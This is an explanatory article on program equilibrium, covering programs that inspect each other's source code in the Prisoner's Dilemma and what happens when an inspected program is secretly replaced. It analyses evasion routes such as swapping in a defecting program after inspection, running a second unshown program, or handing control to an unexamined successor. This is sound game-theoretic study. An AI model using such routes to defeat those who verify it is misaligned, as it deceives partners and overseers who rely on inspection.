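# Self-modification and code replacement after a commitment has been inspected

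## Programs that read each other before they play

Game theory usually assumes that players choose actions and keep their method of choosing private. Since the 1980s, a small literature has studied games in which each player instead submits a written procedure, in most models a computer program, that can read the other players' procedures before choosing an action. Two players who would betray each other in a single anonymous encounter can cooperate in these games, because each can make its cooperation depend on what the other's program contains.

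That inspection is useful only if the program that one player reads is the program that later acts for the other. After the inspection, an agent may rewrite itself, its owner may retrain it, or it may hand its choices to a successor that nobody has examined. Self-modification means an agent changing the program that will choose its later actions. Decision theorists ask whether a rational agent would want to do this, and game theorists ask what other agents can still rely on if the agent might do so.

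### The dilemma and the need for commitment

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, "one-shot" when the players meet only once and so cannot reward or punish each other later. In the story that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* entry, Tanya and Cinque sit in separate cells after a bank robbery, and a prosecutor makes each the same offer. A prisoner who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences on firearms charges. Silence counts as cooperating (with the accomplice) and confession as defecting. With numbers in place of prison terms, the first figure in each cell being the row player's payoff:

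| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

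A promise to cooperate does not help, since the player who made it still gets 5 by breaking it. A commitment, which restricts an agent's own later choices in a way others can rely on, might help. The economist Thomas Schelling, who made this idea central to the theory of bargaining, pointed out that a player can gain by giving up options if the other side knows about it. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional commitment to cooperate is worse than useless, because the other player then knows that defecting will earn 5. The commitment has to depend on what the other player does. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites two examples: a shop's clause that it will match any competitor's price, and a legal contract, which binds each party only if the other also agrees to be bound. Courts can enforce contracts. Without a court, "I will if you will" leaves it unclear who has committed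 to what, but a program can make the condition exact.

### The program game

Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with a copy of itself, and Ariel Rubinstein discussed the same setting in his 1998 book on bounded rationality. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the name and the general theory in *Program Equilibrium*. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in a paper also titled *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

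Any ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma above, can be turned into a program game, in which each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program can read the text of every submitted program, and it must stop and output an action or a probability for each action. The players then receive the payoffs of the original game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program. Tennenholtz uses a language without loops, so every program halts, and he assigns a heavily negative payoff to any player who submits a malformed program.

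Program games rely on an idea that goes back to John von Neumann's early work on computer design. A program is both a list of instructions to execute and a file that another program, or the same one, can open and compare. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma uses both roles in one line, which tells it to cooperate if the two submitted programs have the same text and to defect otherwise.

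If both players submit the copy-matching program, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, even a program that differs by a single space, the comparison fails and the other player's program defects. The deviating player then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 3. Neither player can do better by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which both cooperate. A player who submits the copy-matching program also runs no risk of cooperating with a defector, because the program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which will cooperate too.

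This result is consistent with the argument that defection always gives a higher payoff, because that argument applies when the other player's action is fixed. In the program game, the other player's program is fixed, but its action depends on the program one submits. Switching to a defecting program therefore changes both moves, which makes the outcome with the payoff of 5 unavailable. Two programs that defect unconditionally also form an equilibrium, since neither player can change the other's output by submitting a different program.

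Copy-matching requires identical text, so two players who write the same rule in different words, or encode it differently, will defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Adding a list of acceptable texts helps a little, but somebody has to work out the list in advance.

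### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replace the comparison of texts with a proof. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic (which can express statements about programs), that its opponent will cooperate with it; otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", then it can prove X. Let X be "both FairBots cooperate". A proof of X would make both FairBots cooperate, because of how they are written, so the system can prove that X is true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it can then prove X, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, obtain the same outcome for programs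 with limited resources. Their DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches only proofs of up to k characters, and two copies cooperate once k is large enough. When they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies would do, around 95% guessed that the search would run out and the programs would defect.

Unlike copy-matchers, FairBots can cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases when they use different formal systems. Like the copy-matcher, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms prove only true statements. It does cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste of 2 points. They therefore construct PrudentBot, which defects against such a program but cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

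Self-fulfilling proofs can also work against the players. Critch and colleagues define a mirror image of DUPOC, called CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. But by the same logic, two CUPODs with a large enough search limit find a proof of mutual defection and defect.

### What an equilibrium can sustain

Cooperation at 3 each is one of many outcomes that programs can sustain. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem, named after similar theorems about repeated games, which states that the payoffs attainable in program equilibrium are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some choice of strategies in the original game, possibly randomised, produces them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, the lowest level to which the others can hold that player when the player responds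 as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because the other player's harshest action is to defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1.

The proof generalises the copy-matching program. Every player submits the same text, which contains each player's agreed strategy and, for each possible deviator, the strategies that hold that deviator to the minimax payoff. The program checks which player it is acting for and compares the other submitted programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays that player's agreed strategy. If player i has submitted something different, the remaining programs play the strategies that punish player i, who then gets no more than the minimax payoff and so gains nothing by deviating.

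Many of these equilibria favor one player. Suppose the agreed strategies are that the first player cooperates half the time and the second always does. With the payoffs above, the first player expects 4 (the average of 3 and 5) and the second 1.5 (the average of 3 and 0). The second player would prefer 3, but submitting any other program brings at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. The folk theorem therefore identifies the outcomes the players can sustain but doesn't help them choose one, and if their programs require an exact match, they must agree on one text beforehand. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the equilibria in Tennenholtz's proof "very brittle" for this reason. They study programs that run their opponents' code and so treat any two programs that act alike in the same way.

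### Checked proofs and partial views

Arguments about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) puts the bounded, proof-based version of the theory into Lean, a proof assistant that mechanically checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but this matters little for the theorems because Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. The definitions still have to express the intended concepts, and the researchers designed those themselves.

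Duclaux and colleagues determine what happens when DUPOC plays CUPOD, a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. The two programs are mirror images, with cooperation and defection exchanged, so one would expect them to play opposite actions. Critch and colleagues could not prove this because nothing guaranteed that the proof checker treated the two actions symmetrically. Duclaux and colleagues choose a proof system in which it does. Exchanging the two actions throughout any proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so each program's search succeeds exactly when the other's does, and the actions must differ. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, earning 5 and 0 respectively in the payoffs used here. Some other pairings remain unresolved because their outcomes depend on whether a program can prove, within its own length limit, that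 another program's search of similar length has failed, and nobody knows how long such proofs have to be.

The larger addition is a model of partial transparency. In the earlier models a program receives its opponent's full text, but here it receives only a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted. A fixed rule, the transparency map, determines that distribution from the program the opponent actually submitted. At one extreme, the distribution puts all its weight on the true program, and the model becomes the ordinary program game. At the other extreme, the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action.

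Between the extremes, the outcome depends on whether a player can change its behaviour without changing what the opponent sees. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has undetectable deviations if, for any program and any signal it might receive, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes any action the player chooses. They prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, then without randomisation the outcomes of program equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. This is because a player can always substitute a lookalike that makes the best reply to the opponent's current action, and the opponent's program, which receives the same signal, keeps taking that action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Their example of undetectable deviations is black-box testing, where the opponent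 observes a program's behaviour only on a set of test inputs, so the program can do anything on the rest.

They also ran computations on a library of eight programs, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, and varied how probable a suitable opponent must be before a program cooperates. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. When programs required a probability of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. These thresholds depend on the eight programs and on a convention about the unresolved pairings. Under the opposite convention, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.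 The theorem about undetectable deviations does not depend on the choice of programs or convention, and is more useful for what follows.

### Who runs the programs

In Tennenholtz's formal model, the players give their programs to a single shared computer, which stores and executes them all. The file that one program compares against its own is the same file that the computer executes for the other player, so the comparison cannot go out of date. However, the programs only output a choice of strategy, and Tennenholtz remarks that the computer need not be the authority that carries it out. He assumes that the players' strategies take effect in parallel, as in any one-shot game.

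Later models mostly drop the shared computer and build its effect into their definitions. Critch and colleagues define the outcome of a game by giving each agent the other's source code, and they stipulate that this code is a valid copy of the agent it represents. In the partial-transparency model, a program may see its opponent only imperfectly, but what it sees still comes from the program that will act.

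The application that Critch and colleagues propose for human institutions relies on the same assumption. They imagine two organisations whose representatives inspect each other's policies, culture and personnel, then sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. Given the right internal policies, the prediction is self-fulfilling and needs no contract to enforce it. The reasoning holds only if the inspected policies are still in force when the organisations act, and organisations change their policies.

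None of these models lets a program's owner, or the program itself, replace the program after it has been read and before it acts. A player who could make that switch could show a cooperative program and run a defecting one, and would again be choosing between payoffs of 5 and 3.

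## What happens when a program can be changed after it is read

The program game can represent a switch of programs if it gains one more stage, in which a player may replace its program after the other player has read it. The staged game runs as follows:

1. Each player shows a program.
2. Each player reads the program that the other has shown.
3. Each player may replace its own program with a different one.
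4. The programs now in place run, and each outputs an action.

The payoffs match the Prisoner's Dilemma above (5, 3, 1 and 0). *Cooperative AI*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the same payoffs and lists three requirements for code to work as a commitment: others can inspect the code, they can confirm that it will run as written, and its owner cannot modify it after the inspection. Stage 3 removes the third requirement. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), a paper about agents that can commit to forgetting information, also lists modification after inspection as a difficulty of program equilibrium.

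How the staged game ends depends on which players can use stage 3 and on whether the running programs rely on the text from stage 2 or read each other again.

### Replacement that nobody sees

Suppose both players show the copy-matching program, which cooperates if the two texts are the same, and can then secretly replace it. If both keep it, each gets 3. If one player swaps in a program that always defects, the other player's program still finds a match, because it compares the text it read earlier. It cooperates, so the player who swapped gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both players swap, each gets 1. The choice between keeping and replacing therefore has the same payoffs as the original dilemma. Replacing is better whatever the other player does, so both replace and get 1 each.

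A more sophisticated program does not change this. A program that cooperates only after proving that its opponent will cooperate proves something about the text it read, which is no longer the program that runs. The theorem about undetectable deviations by Duclaux and colleagues covers the general case if one treats a player's choice as a pair of programs, one that the opponent sees and one that runs. Without randomisation, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome. Randomising does not help, since replacing a cooperative program with a defecting one gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector.

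Cooperation still fails if only one player, A, can replace its program. Duclaux and colleagues extend their theorem to this case using the same argument as for two players. In any program equilibrium without randomisation, a player who can deviate undetectably must play the best reply to the other player's action. A's best reply is always to defect. The other player, B, can work this out and would get 0 by cooperating, so B shows a program that defects and both players get 1.

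Being able to replace its program thus leaves A 2 points worse off, because two players who could not do so would have had 3 each. A would give up as many as 2 points to lose this ability, provided that B could see that it was gone.

### Reading again at the moment of acting

Cooperation returns if the programs read each other again in stage 4 and act on what they find. Only the final programs then matter, so the game is again the ordinary program game, and a player who replaces a copy-matching program gets a payoff of at most 1. Mutual defection is still possible. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium in which players do not randomise is also a program equilibrium, however much the programs can see of each other.

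Programmers call the same problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. In the textbook example, a program with special privileges checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by its name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, such as the system's password file. The check was correct when the program made it, but the program then writes to a file it never checked. The usual fix is to open the file first, then check the opened file and write only to that, so that changing where the name points has no effect.

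In the staged game, the last reading has to happen at the same time as the action, because a player who can choose when to replace its program will wait until the other has finished reading it. Suppose B checks A's program once, at a random moment between stage 2 and stage 4. If A replaces the program halfway through that interval, B has an even chance of catching the change, but if A replaces it just before the action, B will almost never catch it. Random checks deter a replacement only if it takes a long time or leaves traces that a later check would reveal.

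### How much cost, detection or trust is enough

In many cases, a player can replace its program only with some penalty or risk. Suppose both players have shown the copy-matching program, and one considers swapping it while expecting the other to keep theirs. Keeping the program gives 3. If swapping carries a penalty of k, it gives 5 − k, which is no more than 3 when k is at least 2. If instead the other player's program has probability d of detecting the swap before acting, and defects when it does, swapping gives 5 with probability 1 − d and 1 with probability d. The average is 5 − 4d, which is no more than 3 when d is at least 1/2.

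A player who cannot or does not want to replace its own program must decide whether it trusts its partner enough to show a cooperative one. Let p be the probability that the partner's shown program is still the one that runs. Cooperating gives 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 3p on average. Showing a program that openly defects gives 1 for certain, so cooperating is at least as good when p is at least 1/3.

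The general conditions use the standard letters for the payoffs: T (temptation, here 5), R (reward, 3), P (punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0).

| What supports the commitment | General condition | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost k of replacing a program | k ≥ T − R | k ≥ 2 |
| Chance d that the other player's program notices in time | d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) | d ≥ 1/2 |
| Probability p that the partner's shown program still runs | p ≥ (P − S) / (R − S) | p ≥ 1/3 |

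If replacing a program has a cost k and is detected with probability d, a player gains nothing from the replacement when d is at least (T − R − k) / (T − P). A cost of 1 therefore lowers the chance of detection needed to deter replacement from 1/2 to 1/4.

The trust condition changes the conclusion about the game in which only A might be able to replace its program. If B is sure that A can replace it, both get 1. If B thinks there is an even chance that A cannot, B expects 1.5 from cooperating and shows the copy-matching program. An A who can replace its program then gets 5, and an A who cannot gets 3. The secret ability is therefore valuable only while enough players lack it. Once B thinks the chance that A lacks the ability is below 1/3, B defects openly, and even an A who never had it gets 1.

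Some cooperation is possible even when k, the amount deducted from a player's payoff for replacing its program, is too small to deter replacement entirely. When k lies between 1 and 2, a player gains by replacing its program if the other player keeps theirs, but not if the other also replaces. In one equilibrium, each player keeps its program with probability k − 1. With k = 1.5, each keeps it half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5, more than the 1 from open defection. By the trust condition, showing the copy-matching program is worthwhile in this equilibrium only if k − 1 is at least 1/3. Cooperation is therefore possible some of the time once k reaches 4/3, and all of the time once it reaches 2.

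### Players who may be seen changing their minds

In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) reached the detection condition without using programs. They consider players who believe that if they changed their strategy, the other player might find out and change theirs too. They call such players translucent, in contrast to the opaque players of ordinary game theory.

In Halpern and Pass's example, two large firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued carries a large penalty p, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each firm must discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing too, it will prefer to cooperate when pε is greater than r. With a penalty of 10 and a reward of 1, a leak probability of just over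 10% is enough. This matches the detection condition in the table, since (T − R) / (T − P) equals r/p here. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both gain from spying on each other.

Halpern and Pass consider firms that reveal a change of plan while both sides can still respond to it. They give two reasons for not modeling this as a game with explicit stages for leaks and reactions. A reaction to a leak might itself leak, with no limit to the number of rounds, and it becomes unclear what it means for a player to "intend" an action that it may yet revise. Instead, they let each player hold a belief about where play would settle if it switched. The staged game with programs avoids the regress because nobody can respond once a program has noticed or failed to notice and then acted.

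Halpern and Pass also ask which strategies rational players might choose if each believes that the others would stay rational even if it switched strategies. If players believe that the others' strategies would stay the same, the answer is the usual one, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. If any belief about the others' reaction is allowed, a strategy is ruled out only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative, and the test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best payoff from cooperating is 3 and the worst from defecting is 1, so cooperation passes. Rational players could therefore choose either action until something settles what they believe about being seen.

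*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) applies the idea to experiments in which people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. In its version of the dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. A player believes that the other will cooperate with probability β, and that the other would notice a change of mind with probability α and then defect. Cooperating gives βb − c on average, and defecting gives (1 − α)βb, because the other player then cooperates with probability only (1 − α)β. Cooperation is therefore rational exactly when αβb is at least c.

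If the player is certain that its partner will cooperate, β is 1 and the condition becomes α ≥ c/b, which is again the detection condition. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the same reasoning gives α ≥ (1 + β) / 4β. The chance of detection must then be at least 1/2 when β = 1, 3/4 when β = 1/2, and 1 when β = 1/3. The detection threshold and the trust threshold in the table are therefore the two ends of a single curve. A player who is less sure of its partner needs a greater chance of being caught for keeping its own program to be worthwhile.

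Capraro and Halpern extend the calculation to larger groups and find that adding players makes cooperation easier in a public goods game but harder in price competition. In a public goods game, players contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. If each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every member, two players need αβ to equal 1, but eleven players need only 0.1, because more people might notice a defection and withhold their own contributions. In price competition, the lowest bidder takes the whole market, so a single undercutting rival leaves a cooperating firm with nothing.

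The theory has only indirect support as an account of human behaviour. Capraro and Halpern point out that people defect more often when they know the other player's choice (90% in a 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky) than when they do not (63%). Translucency would explain this, because a player who has already chosen cannot react to the other's change of mind. But nobody had measured α, the chance of detection, and another model, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever ends up worst off, predicts the same main regularities in these games. When the players are programs, the chance of detection depends on how the programs run and who can look at them, so the players can in principle work it out in advance.

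### Commitments seen through noise

Economists have studied a related problem with moving first. A firm that visibly commits to a high output can induce its rival to produce less. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the rival's observation of the commitment eliminates the advantage of committing first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, built a small game of this kind for an experiment. The leader chooses a high or an ordinary output, and the follower then either yields by producing little or holds to its ordinary output. The leader's payoff comes first:

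| | Follower yields | Follower holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses high output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses ordinary output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader chooses the high output, the follower's best reply is to yield, and the leader gets 4.80. Suppose instead that the follower receives the wrong signal with probability ε. In an equilibrium without randomisation, the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it ignores any contrary signal as an error. Because the leader's choice then no longer affects the follower, the leader does better with the ordinary output whichever reply the follower makes. The only equilibrium without randomisation therefore gives the leader 3.20, whether ε is 10% or one in a million.

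The detection condition seems far more forgiving, since a commitment in the staged game can survive even if half of all replacements go unnoticed. But the copy-matching program in that game responds to a replacement automatically, and it never mistakes an unchanged program for a changed one. Bagwell's follower decides how to respond after seeing the signal, and has good reason to dismiss it as an error. A player who could override its own program's response, and who knew that the program sometimes reported a replacement by mistake, would be in a similar position.

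Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding randomised strategies. In the relevant equilibrium of Huck and Müller's game, the leader chooses the high output with probability 1 − ε, where ε is the signal's error rate. A follower who receives the "ordinary" signal therefore thinks it equally likely to be true or false, and is indifferent between yielding and holding. It can then hold often enough to discourage the leader from departing from its commitment more often. When ε is 1%, the follower yields about 49% of the time after an "ordinary" signal, and the leader's expected payoff is 4.78. When ε is 10%, the leader's expected payoff is still 4.60. As ε shrinks, the outcome approaches the one with perfect observation.

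The game still has the equilibrium that Bagwell identified, along with a third one close to it, so the existence of a better equilibrium does not settle which one people will play. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria picks the one favourable to the leader. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the result to any number of players. For almost all payoffs, when the noise is small, at least one equilibrium is close to an outcome that credible commitment would produce without noise, though some of these outcomes may have no equilibrium near them.

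Huck and Müller's experiment supports the more favourable equilibrium. They assigned 40 economics students to each noise level, half of them as leaders, and had them play five rounds with a new opponent each time. In the first round, 15 of 20 leaders chose the high output under perfect observation, 13 with 1% noise and 7 with 10% noise. By the fifth round the numbers were 14, 19 and 14. Noise discouraged leaders at first, roughly as Bagwell's result would suggest, but the effect faded with experience. The session with 1% noise ended closer to the outcome theory predicts for perfect observation than the session with perfect observation did. Huck and Müller suspect that the students in the latter session got bored.

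Costly observation raises the same difficulty as a noisy signal. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, when a follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if observation were impossible, because a follower who is sure of the leader's choice has no reason to pay. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Randomising can also restore it. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds such an equilibrium, which fully preserves the value of commitment in a contest where the second mover chooses how precise a signal to buy.

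The staged game has a similar solution when re-reading lowers the reader's payoff. Suppose only A can replace its program, and B's program is fixed except that B may re-read A's just before the action, which lowers B's payoff by 0.05. If A never replaced its program, B would not re-read, and A would then gain by replacing it. In equilibrium both randomise. B re-reads half the time, so A averages 3 whether it replaces its program or keeps it. A replaces its program 5% of the time. Re-reading gives B 1 instead of 0 in those cases, an average gain of 0.05 that exactly offsets the reduction in its payoff. A expects 3 and B expects 2.85, so the players lose very little when the reduction is this small, even though neither can be fully trusted.

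### Contracts rewritten in secret

A player can also try to commit by contract, for example by hiring someone to play the game and paying them so that they want to cooperate. If the other players can see the contract and know that it will last, it changes what they expect. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that an unobservable contract makes no difference to the Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract fully solves the ordinary problems of hiring an agent and that the employer and the agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The reason is similar to the one for secret replacement. The other players' actions can't depend on terms they can't see, so the employer might as well write whatever contract produces the best reply to those actions.

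The same weakness affects penalties that a third party is supposed to enforce. Suppose A deposits 2 points with a third party, to be forfeited if A replaces its program. This makes the replacement cost 2, just enough to deter A. But after B has read A's program and relied on the deposit, A can privately offer the third party 0.5 to waive the penalty. A then replaces the program and gets 4.5 instead of 3, and the third party gets 0.5 instead of nothing, so both prefer the new deal. A larger deposit would not change that. If B foresees this, B defects and A ends up with 1.

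In their survey of this problem, *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, Dewatripont and Maskin note that courts seldom stop the parties to a contract from replacing it by mutual agreement. They explain that this freedom can only hurt parties whose contract already covers every eventuality, because those parties could have written any helpful change into the original.

Katz's two conditions rarely hold in practice. Katz shows that when they fail, terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk can also credibly commit the agent in its dealings with others. The employer has its own reasons for such terms, so outsiders can expect them without reading the contract. A program's commitment may be credible for a similar reason if its owner depends on the program for other work and would lose more than 2 points by replacing it. No third party can waive that loss, and B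 needs only a rough estimate of its size.

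## What counts as changing the code

In the staged game, a player changes the code by putting one program in place of another. An agent can depart from what it showed in other ways too, and a safeguard against one kind of change may do nothing about the rest. Five cases cover most of the possibilities:

| Case | Who brings it about | What is different at the time of the action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent edits its program | The agent | The program's text |
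| The agent learns | The agent, together with whatever it encounters | Its stored data, but not its program |
| The owner retrains or swaps the agent | The owner | The data, the text or both |
| The agent hands its resources to another program | The agent | Which program makes the choice |
| A second, unshown program acts beside the shown one | The player who runs both | Nothing in the shown program |

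Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce its errors. Some people count all such learning as self-modification, while others reserve the word for a system that itself chooses when to run the procedure and on what data. The second usage is more helpful to a player who has to rely on an agent, because it depends on who decides. A player who reads the agent's program may be able to tell when the agent will choose to train, but can't tell when its owner will.

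### The argument that there is no gap

One could object that there is no gap between inspection and action. A program's source and inputs determine everything it does, including any rewriting of itself, so an inspector who sees the source has already seen the rewriting.

A version of this argument came up in the comments on *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that explains the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's model of blackmail. In the model, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10. Each of them would lose 100 if he revealed it. The two exchange source code, and the baron picks a rule for responding to whatever she does. If he picks "stay silent if she pays, reveal if she doesn't", and she takes that rule as settled, she pays 10 to avoid losing 100, and he never has to carry out the threat. His other possible rules would give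 him 0 or −100.

One commenter suggested that whoever commits first wins, since there is no point in threatening a countess who is already known to refuse. Another replied that there is no "first", because people's source code already commits them to certain actions and they can only carry them out. On this view, someone who seems to make a commitment is at most discovering or announcing what their code was going to do anyway. A third commenter objected that an agent can edit its source code, recompile it and run the result, but added that an agent will do so if its existing code treats the edit as a suitable action. This concedes that the agent's code already commits it to certain actions.

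An inspector can also see a program's source without knowing what the program will do. In *Joey Marcellino's shortform*, Marcellino doubts that proofs about source code remain tractable when the "source code" is a neural network. Even an inspector who could work out everything the source implies would miss some of the five kinds of change.

### Edits that the source contains

The argument works best when the agent edits itself. Suppose someone adds a line to the copy-matching program, telling it to overwrite its own file with "defect" once the clock passes noon. An inspector who reads the program at eleven sees this line and knows that the program will defect at one o'clock. An ordinary copy-matching program would find that the texts differ and defect, and a proof-based program such as FairBot would find no proof of cooperation. The added line is just a roundabout way of writing a program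 that defects in the afternoon. (If both players submit the version with the extra line, their texts match, but after noon both programs defect. Copy-matching only guarantees that the two programs are the same.)

Suppose the program overwrites itself when a certain password arrives. The source determines how the program responds to every possible message, but not which message will arrive, so the inspector has seen the rule for rewriting but doesn't know whether its condition will be met. The argument's first premise is about both the source and the inputs, but in the second, the inspector has only the source.

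A cautious inspector can require the program to cooperate whatever input it receives. This excludes the program with the password, but also many programs that would almost certainly have cooperated, including any that lets its owner correct errors later. In the extreme case, the inspected program is an interpreter, which reads another program as input and runs it. The interpreter's own text never has to change, and the inspector cannot learn from it whether the interpreter will cooperate.

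### Does a program that learns change its code?

Learning is a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a program stores a number that starts at 2, rises by 1 whenever a partner cooperates, and falls by 1 whenever a partner defects. The program cooperates as long as the number is above zero. If two partners defect between the inspection and the action, the number falls to zero and the program defects. Its text hasn't changed, so a check that compares only the text will report no change.

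If an inspector also reads the stored number, and the program can meet at most one partner before it acts, the inspector can be sure that the number will not fall below 1 and that the program will still cooperate. The argument that there is no gap can therefore still hold when the program learns, provided that the inspector reads the data as well as the program and can limit what the program will experience in the meantime.

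The commenters on *The Blackmail Equation* disagreed about whether such a program has changed its code. One pointed out that ordinary computer programs have a fairly sharp boundary between source code and data, but that brains probably don't and future AI systems might not. In that sense, the baron's source code changes whenever he learns anything, whether he wants it to or not. The same commenter maintained that the original source code still "contains all the information". It does contain how the baron would respond to each possible experience, but it can't contain what he will actually do, since two barons with the same original code may act differently after different experiences.

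The commenters also disagreed about which version counts after a deliberate edit. Their example was a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads its instructions from a tape. One side held that the tape's original contents matter most because they describe the agent's strategy, and that an edited version is useful only as evidence about the original. The other side answered that a tape can direct a device to remove and alter the tape, after which only the new instructions run. The baron could even destroy every copy of his original code.

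The choice between these views affects the payoffs. Suppose the baron edits his program so that he will carry out his threat even though it costs him 100. If the countess responds to the edited program, she pays and he gains 10. If she considers why he made the edit, she may refuse to pay anyone who edits himself to get paid. If the baron foresees this, he leaves his program alone, and both get 0.

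In the blackmail case, the edit comes before the countess reads the program, but in a program game with a gap it comes afterward. The reader's payoff in that game depends on the program that runs, so the original is useful only if it lets the reader predict that program.

Much of the dispute turned out to be about words. One participant thought that both sides would probably predict the same behaviour in any given case. Another, FAWS, had argued that a strategy one is considering becomes one's own only when one commits to it. FAWS and an opponent settled their part of the dispute by specifying the times their claims referred to. Which algorithm an agent implements at 10 a.m. is a fixed fact, and so is which algorithm it implements at 11 a.m., but the two algorithms can differ. An inspector who reads the program at 10 a.m. and relies on it at 11 a.m. can work out the later algorithm from the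 earlier one only if nothing from outside affects the agent during that hour, or if the inspector also knows what does.

### Changes that the source does not contain

The first premise is true of the program, but it does not cover an owner who retrains or replaces the agent. The inspector needs to predict the player, which consists of the program and an owner who can change it. One could extend the argument by treating the owner as a larger program whose behaviour also follows from its makeup and inputs, but the inspector has not seen that program. In the staged game's secret replacement, for example, the copy-matching program has no instruction to replace itself, and reading it more carefully would not reveal what its owner is about to do.

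When an agent hands its resources to another program, the shown source may contain the instruction to do so. The inspector then knows that a handover will happen. What follows depends on where the other program comes from:

- If its full text is in the shown source, the inspector can read it in advance.
- If the agent will write it according to rules in the shown source, the inspector can in principle work it out, given the inputs to those rules.
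- If the agent will fetch it from elsewhere, it is an input that the inspector has not seen.

A program can also keep a promise but make it useless by handing over control. Suppose a program promises never to spend a shared fund on itself, then transfers control of the fund to another program and stops. The first program has kept its promise, but the second program never made one. An inspector who wants to rely on the promise has to check what happens to the fund as well as what the first program does.

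A player can defect without changing the inspected program by running a second one. Suppose two players each agree to take no more than half of a common stock. A shows B a program that takes exactly half, and that program runs unaltered, but another of A's programs, which B has never seen, takes part of B's half. Both premises of the argument are true, and so is its conclusion, because B has seen every rewrite that the shown program will ever perform. But the argument covers only that program, while B's payoff depends on everything that acts for A, so A can still defect.

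The argument does hold for a sealed system. If the inspector reads the program and its data, knows every input the program will receive, and can be sure that nobody else can write to the machine and that no other program acts for the same player, then the inspection covers everything up to the action. Most of these conditions concern the machine and its surroundings, so reading the source cannot establish them.

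### Running now, running later and running elsewhere

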